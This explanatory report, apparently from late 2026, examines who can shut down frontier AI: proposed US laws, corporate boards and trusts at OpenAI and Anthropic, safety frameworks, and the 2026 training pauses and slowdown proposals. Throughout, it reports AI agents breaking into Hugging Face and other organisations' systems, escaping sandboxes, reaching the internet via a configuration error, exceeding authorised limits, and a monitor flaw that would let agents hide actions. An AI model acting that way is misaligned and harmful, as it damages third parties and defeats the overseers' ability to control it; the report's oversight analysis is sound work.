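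Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress make the main shutdown decision itself. Their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI able to disempower humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office argues that the public must determine humanity's future, rather than a few company owners. It says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop if their models outpaced their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to honour those promises.

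A ban passed by Congress would have a stronger mandate than any secretary's order, but the bill's definitions are a problem. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the bill might ban existing models that few people would call superintelligent. The pause also ends only when the government has finished its own work, so a president could prolong it by leaving the agency unstaffed or end it with weak rules, depending on their view of AI.

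The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, which leaves ministers there dependent on general law in an emergency.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a legal off switch, which would withdraw a system's permission to operate instead of disabling its hardware. In 2023 she joined Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in calling for a national registry of large AI models. If the law allowed companies to sell or use only registered models, a regulator could stop one by suspending its registration. Every cloud provider and business customer would then have a legal reason to drop it, even if the developer refused to cooperate. A suspension could also apply to open-weight models that businesses run on their own servers, which an order to the developer can't stop. It would do little to stop criminals, who would ignore the registry. It would also be no faster than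 a kill switch unless model hosts could learn of the suspension immediately.

### The case against a shutdown power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a mandatory kill switch could make AI less safe. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warned of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires instead of competing to do better. This can happen when a standard is easy to meet, and a kill switch requirement is easy to meet because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

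But he assumes that companies would otherwise compete on safety, and the July incident is poor evidence of that. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue in June, when there was no federal standard to make them complacent. A legal minimum also doesn't prevent a company from doing more, particularly if customers can sue it when something goes wrong. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. He may be right about the law, but the harder problem in July was noticing that something needed to be shut down.

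Thierer also doubted that the government could use the power in time, and the dates of the Hugging Face incident support his doubt. He thought it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He gave no estimate of how likely, but the Californian ruling that the Defense Department had retaliated against Anthropic makes misuse a serious worry. Under Lieu's bill, an official who wanted to retaliate against a company could search its model for an unintended goal, and would probably find one.

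The AI Kill Switch Act also poses a less obvious danger to users. It lets the secretary order the suspension of an account that the secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's own terms. Once a covered incident has occurred, officials could try to use this power to cut off a journalist or a political campaign. The proportionality requirement should prevent that, but only the company can appeal, and it may not care enough about one customer to do so. Congress could remove the risk by limiting these suspensions to accounts involved in the incident.

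Supporters of the bill can reply that the government has already shown it can stop a model under looser laws, so refusing to write a better law protects nobody from abuse. This is a good reply to people who oppose any shutdown power, provided that the new law replaces the old methods. A law that only added another power would not answer Thierer's objection.

Officials' lack of expertise is another concern. Some of the triggers in Lieu's bill, such as the number of deaths, take little technical skill to assess. But judging whether a model has concealed its intentions is an open research problem, and most of the evidence would come from the company under investigation. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are becoming harder to oversee and understand. That is a problem for the developer's staff as well as for officials.

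The FRONTIER Act has a better answer to this. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors and give them access to records and staff. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who would then have an expert opinion from someone other than the developer. Auditors may still be lenient with the companies that pay them, which is presumably why the bill requires Congress's watchdog to report every year on the auditors' independence.

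A developer could also argue that an order to withdraw a model restricts free speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but it let the government regulate what the code does. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI. An order that stops a model from breaking into computers would probably survive a challenge because it concerns conduct, but an order prompted by a model's political answers should not survive.

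In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor who blocks a film must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. That rule may not cover shutdown orders, but its reasoning applies to them, since a temporary restraint can do its damage before any judge sees it. The FRONTIER Act offers weak protection against this damage. Until there is a final order, courts could hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether they could hear a claim that a particular order was retaliation.

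### Limits that both sides could accept

People who fear rogue AI want officials to be able to act within hours, while people who fear the government want officials to have to prove their case. A shutdown power can satisfy both groups if it requires little evidence for a short stop and more for a longer one, because the cost of a mistake grows with each day the system is offline. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing a model costs the company and its customers $20 million a day, and that officials fear $1 billion of damage. A three-day stop would cost $60 million, so it would be worthwhile if it had at least a 6% chance of preventing the damage. A 45-day stop would cost $900 million and need at least a 90% chance. A threat to many lives would justify a long stop at much lower odds, but a longer stop would still need better evidence than a shorter one.

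The law should base its triggers on what a system has done or is about to do, and it should specify the harm. Lieu's definition of loss of control is too broad for this, and his exemption for testing is too generous. Congress could fix the exemption by counting any incident in which a system reaches people or computers outside the test without permission. Companies could then freely provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment, but an escape like July's would plainly count. Developers have reason to accept this because they could be victims too, as Hugging Face was.

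Officials should give the company their reasons and evidence in writing when they issue the order, and soon afterwards publish a version without any dangerous details. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but it requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, so a provisional order that lapsed could stay secret. The government can fairly ask for a few days' secrecy while attackers can still exploit a flaw. After that, it would have to explain what it still needs to keep secret.

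Court review should come much sooner than the FRONTIER Act allows. The June order lasted 18 days, so under the Act it would have ended during the provisional stage, before Anthropic could ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough. Lieu's bill lets a company go to court at once but sets no timetable. Congress could combine the two bills by keeping the order in force while a judge holds a hearing within, say, a week. This would not weaken the power in a real emergency, because the system would stay off in the meantime.

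An expiry date makes officials decide again whether to continue an order that would otherwise stay in force by default. The June letter applied "until further notice", and an order under Lieu's bill would in effect do the same. The FRONTIER Act lets a provisional order last 45 days, which is long for an order based on a preliminary judgement. But its ban on a second provisional order on the same facts is valuable, because officials could otherwise keep renewing an order indefinitely on a weak case. People who fear catastrophe need not object to expiry dates, because the secretary can renew a final order for as long as the danger lasts.

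Every order should also state what the company must do to get its system back. The FRONTIER Act requires this. Under the act, the secretary must lift the order once the conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must answer a company's request within 14 days. Congress should also require the conditions to relate to the danger named in the order, since Anthropic's promises before Fable 5 returned went well beyond fixing the problem.

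These limits would achieve little if officials could avoid them by using another law. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and makes other orders given for that reason unenforceable. But officials could still avoid the limits by giving a different reason. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a future secretary could cite the same risk while worrying about something else. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply these limits to any order that takes a model away from the general public, whatever the stated reason.

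## Can a company's board stop its own AI?

A company's directors can order the shutdown of a model the company owns at any time. They don't need a shutdown law to do this, and judges would rarely interfere. It is less certain that the order would hold, because directors depend on executives, engineers and investors, who may all want the system to keep running. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

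### Who decides inside a company

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the executives run the business. Most shutdown decisions never reach the board, because an engineer can end a test and a chief executive can delay a release. The board matters when the executives want to carry on and someone has to overrule them. Shareholders can't normally order the company to withdraw a model, but they can vote out directors who refuse to. At OpenAI, a foundation chooses all of the directors in place of ordinary shareholders, and at Anthropic, a trust chooses most of them.

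Delaware law requires both companies' directors to inform themselves properly and to put the company's interests before their own. If they do so and act in good faith, courts generally leave their business decisions alone. The board of an ordinary company could therefore withdraw a profitable model because it feared lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Its legal position would be weaker if it said it was giving up profit purely for the good of humanity, since Delaware courts expect such a board ultimately to serve its shareholders. Directors also risk being sued if they ignore a danger. In 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety.

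A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must also consider a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board with that duty can openly give up revenue for safety. But it can also keep a risky model running and say it weighed all three, because the law sets no formula for the balance. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the result, even though other people also bear the risk.

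### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI's business. Its six members included Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November the other four members used that power to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. They told him minutes beforehand. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that they had lost confidence in him.

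Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits, got little notice. Several investors pressed for Altman's return, and a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was in doubt. On 20 November Microsoft put Altman and Brockman in charge of a new research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the removal. By then the board had appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Altman returned on 22 November, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

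The crisis is only indirect evidence about shutdowns, because the board never tried to stop an AI system. It does show that a board with undisputed legal authority can still lose if nearly all the staff can leave together and another company is ready to hire them. If the directors had halted a training run, the staff could have made the same threat and continued the work at Microsoft.

The directors also weakened their own position by giving no examples of what Altman had concealed. Employees had to choose between a popular executive and a board that hadn't explained its accusation. A board that stopped one model and showed staff its evidence might keep more of their support, but it would still have to persuade people whose shares would lose value if the model stayed off.

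The public record supports a narrower account of the crisis than the fight over safety that many people remember. The board's statement was about candour. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, denied that any specific disagreement about safety had caused the removal. Stronger claims came later. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board. It alleged that Altman had misled directors and managers, particularly on safety. These are accusations from people on one side of the dispute. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", though according to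 *The New Yorker* nobody released a written report.

The allegation that Altman misinformed the board matters for shutdowns even if he and the directors agreed about every model. Directors meet occasionally and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. If they can't rely on what those executives report, they can't tell when a system needs to be shut down.

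### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The crisis prompted OpenAI to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. After Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta intervened, it kept the nonprofit in charge and turned the business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. But it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

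Jennings and Bonta set conditions before they agreed not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists two that are relevant to shutdowns. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same safety information as its directors.

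OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, and give him 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to change the company's mission or give up its sole right to appoint directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general can seek a court's help in a dispute over the conditions. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, told Obsolete that the mission-only rule and the committee's powers were "silver linings".

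These conditions give the public limited representation. Delaware's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings answers to the voters of one small state, which is a weak mandate for representing everyone, but voters cannot remove OpenAI's directors at all.

The committee's powers have gaps. The attorneys general mentioned halting a release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test. The committee could perhaps have intervened in that test through its approval right or its general power to require safety measures, though neither document mentions stopping a test or a training run. The foundation's independence is also limited. It had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. The rest may serve on both boards, and so supervise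 decisions they helped make. The company's compliance chief helps provide the annual training they must take on their duties.

Kolter's committee also needs staff who can tell it when a model is dangerous. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen objected more broadly at the time of the restructuring, telling *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board arguably tried to, but it was defeated, so its example does little to refute him.

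### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says the trust has no part in daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If Amodei refused to stop a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to overrule him, or replace them with others who would. That could work for a decision about next year's model but would be too slow to stop an agent that had already escaped.

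For part of 2026, the trust did not have a working majority on the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors elected by shareholders on 7 October, three elected by the trust, and one seat that the trust had yet to fill. Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines over whether to stop a model.

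Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public investors cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. Through a jointly owned company, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic warning investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Because they received this warning before buying shares, investors who sued over a costly shutdown would find it hard to argue that they had not expected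 such a decision.

The trust's power relative to the founders is less clear, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. After reading the share filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, people with a great deal of money at stake have the final say over a shutdown. Each founder held more than 240 million shares in September, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their conflict of interest but does not remove it.

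Expertise is another concern. In late October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The drug industry has long experience of withdrawing dangerous products, which may be more useful to a board than programming skill. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what a model had done. Mowshowitz thinks the trust, too, looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In October it added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

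That pressure can come from financial commitments and employees as well as votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and needs revenue from customers to pay for them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that its stronger finances made it more resolved. The company's finances support him in the near term. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the share sale, enough to pay that sum three times over. But it could not pay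 the rest without years of growing revenue. A long halt would also lower the value of its employees' shares, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much power employees have when they act together.

### Promises to halt, and the freedom to drop them

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

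OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. The April 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI had reason to worry about rivals, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others continue. But this exception weakens the commitment most under intense competition, when executives are also most tempted to take risks.

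A board that writes its own halting rule can also change it. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and justify any material change within 30 days, so outsiders at least find out about changes. But it lets the developers decide when they should stop. The conditions on OpenAI are firmer in one respect, because they let Kolter's committee halt a release that the framework allows, so loosening the framework does not remove that power. Amodei, by contrast, named no threshold in his promise on listing day and no one who could hold him to it.

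### The "Who Can Say No?" test

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions to tell real authority from a description of it. The first is who inside an organisation can stop a system and is accountable for letting it run. The second is who outside can check that decision and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else could measure, and point to a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has done neither may say so, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer that to a description of a process. They treat anything that lacks one of the four as a non-answer.

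OpenAI has disclosed enough for the first question to be applied to it. The agreement with California names Kolter as the committee's chair, but the power to halt a release belongs to the committee, and the authors want an individual who can explain the decision afterwards. In September, OpenAI decided to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) and *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) both quote Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither identifies the person who made the decision.

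The committee's authority dates from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, and OpenAI signed the agreement with California on 27 October 2025. Neither attorney general requires OpenAI to publish how many releases the committee has reviewed, delayed or changed, though the company could include those figures in the annual public report it must write on its mission.

OpenAI as a company does well on the last requirement. It ended all use of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. But neither article on the Astra decision mentions Kolter's committee, so these cases don't show that the committee can stop a release that the executives want. OpenAI fails the strict version of the test because it has neither a named decision-maker nor a number.

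That result is better evidence about disclosure than about danger, because OpenAI was not answering the authors' questions and may keep better records than it publishes. A company could also pass the test by naming a careless executive who had once cancelled a minor product. The authors accept that no theory proves their measures will work. Three of the authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such reviews. But the test takes little effort, and a company that can't name the person who decides will struggle to show that anyone is in charge.

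### How much to leave to companies

The strongest argument for letting companies decide is that a developer can see its own systems' records, controls the computers they run on, and can act without first convincing an official. In the incidents Perez studied, companies stopped slightly more AI systems than public authorities did. Boards can also act on a suspicion too weak to justify a government order. If directors think there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous, they can hold it back for a month without proving anything to a judge.

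The argument against relying on a board is that a company bears the whole cost of stopping its AI but only part of the cost of carrying on. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $1 billion by delaying a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss from the damage is only $150 million. A board that considered only shareholders' money would release the model, while a board bound by OpenAI's mission-only rule would delay it if the directors obeyed the rule and got an honest estimate of the risk from employees who own shares themselves.

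Public benefit law lets directors consider the people who would suffer the other $18.5 trillion of damage, but it also lets the directors decide what those people would want. Even a conscientious board therefore has no mandate from them to continue.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest modelling AI oversight on bank supervision. A bank supervisor can work inside the bank, but the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, and the steps for escalating from a question to an order are known to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators with access and a right to publish are still only auditors, because they can't halt anything. They propose a contract that would let an independent supervisor block the largest training runs, the release of the most capable models, and the use of autonomous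 agents outside a sandbox. The laboratories would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor.

Under such a contract, the company could still stop anything it liked, so it could act as quickly and with as much knowledge as before. It just couldn't continue over a supervisor's objection. But a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, and the authors expect that unwilling companies will eventually need a law. Even with a law, a supervisor might not act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

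## Can one company, or one country, stop on its own?

A supervisor inside one laboratory could stop that laboratory, but its rivals would carry on. Companies can stop their own work for a while, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Staying stopped is harder, because competitors win customers in the meantime and may build the same dangerous system anyway. Governments that restrain their own developers have the same worry about foreign developers.

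### What companies paused in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This pause covered models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. The interruption was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

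The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, along with internal work in which those models used software tools. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes. Some succeeded by exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and the company fixed what they found.

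OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a separate review, in which they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

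OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release did not by itself stop OpenAI from using the model or training it further.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

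Anthropic's longest delay came later, when Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so it had new models to sell during the delay.

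None of these pauses appears to have taken a product away from customers, and rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

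### Why each developer carries on

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might keep going even if it would like everyone to stop. Two equal developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause for a year. If they make the same choice, they share the market and each earns $10 billion. If only one pauses, the other takes $8 billion of its business. Each developer that continues adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion, so its decision to continue costs both itself and its rival an expected $5 billion.

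| Results in $ billion | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −3, B: 13 |
| **A continues** | A: 13, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B pauses, A makes $13 billion by continuing and $10 billion by pausing. If B continues, A breaks even by continuing and loses $3 billion by pausing. A is therefore $3 billion better off continuing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both continue and break even, although each would have made $10 billion if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

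A promise to pause is not enough, because A would do best by promising and then training in secret. Verification helps by letting each company pause on condition that the other does. Suppose inspectors catch a secret training run after three months and the honest company then resumes work. If profits and risks build up evenly over the year, the cheat gets $3.25 billion in the first three months and nothing afterwards, much less than the $10 billion it would have got by keeping its promise. Cheating would pay only if it stayed hidden for more than about nine months.

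A binding rule changes the payoffs. If a regulator imposes a $5 billion fine on any company that continues, A gets only $8 billion by continuing while B pauses, and loses $5 billion if both continue, so pausing is better for A whatever B does. Any fine above $3 billion would be enough if the regulator caught every violation, but with a 50% chance of catching each one, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion. For comparison, the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

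The result depends on how large the danger is. If each developer added 10 percentage points to the risk instead of 5, A would gain $8 billion of business by continuing but lose $10 billion in expected damage, so it would pause even if B did not. A company would therefore have a selfish reason to stop alone, but only if it believed the danger was that large.

Short pauses don't fit the table either. In September, OpenAI gave up 11 days of training and got more secure systems in return, which benefited it whatever its rivals did. The events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will stop to fix problems, but no leading developer has yet stopped for long enough to seriously risk its position.

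### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day the number of signatories had passed 1,200, and Fortune listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

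By 12 September Amodei thought that point had come, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also answered the old question of what anyone would do with the extra time, arguing that today's models misbehave in ways that people can study, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thought another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

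Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei was proposing to make companies take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt training.

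Embedded evaluators would provide the verification missing from the example, but only if rivals trusted them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to delay a model on the word of a firm its main competitor pays. Evaluators would be easier to trust if all the companies paid them through a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for their proposed supervisor.

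An agreement on pace might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a pact among rivals to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. That act was written to help companies do research together, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing to do less. A company can still slow down alone, and competitors can generally lobby for a law together. Congress could also create an exemption for safety agreements, ideally with officials present to make sure the companies don't discuss prices or divide up customers.

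The antitrust concern is substantive because companies that agree to hold back can gain from it, as members of an ordinary cartel do. In the example, each company's result improves from nothing to $10 billion. A safety pact differs in that it also protects the public, but the companies are poorly placed to judge whether theirs does. The American Conservative shares the earlier critics' worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the current race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Both objections are good reasons to let a public authority decide whether companies may agree to slow down, and on what terms, though neither proves that the danger is invented.

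The White House took a much weaker approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

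None of those four promises requires a company to slow down, and the auditor gets no power to stop it. The accord therefore doesn't change the payoffs in the table, though its audits could become a basis for verification if the companies adopted common standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, the signatories agreed that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

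Two months later, Amodei asked for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing requirements for risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and two limits on speed. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own frontier models, with an exception for safety research. It could hardly wait 90 days alone without giving up most of a typical lead, but a law would impose the same wait on its American competitors.

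A waiting period is only useful if people can learn enough about the model while they wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. If checking took 120 days, for example, Congress would know that a 60-day wait was too short. A published figure would also make it harder for officials to extend the wait for political reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, was concerned about such abuse. He complained that Amodei had worried at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the regulators, Freedom Bunker reported.

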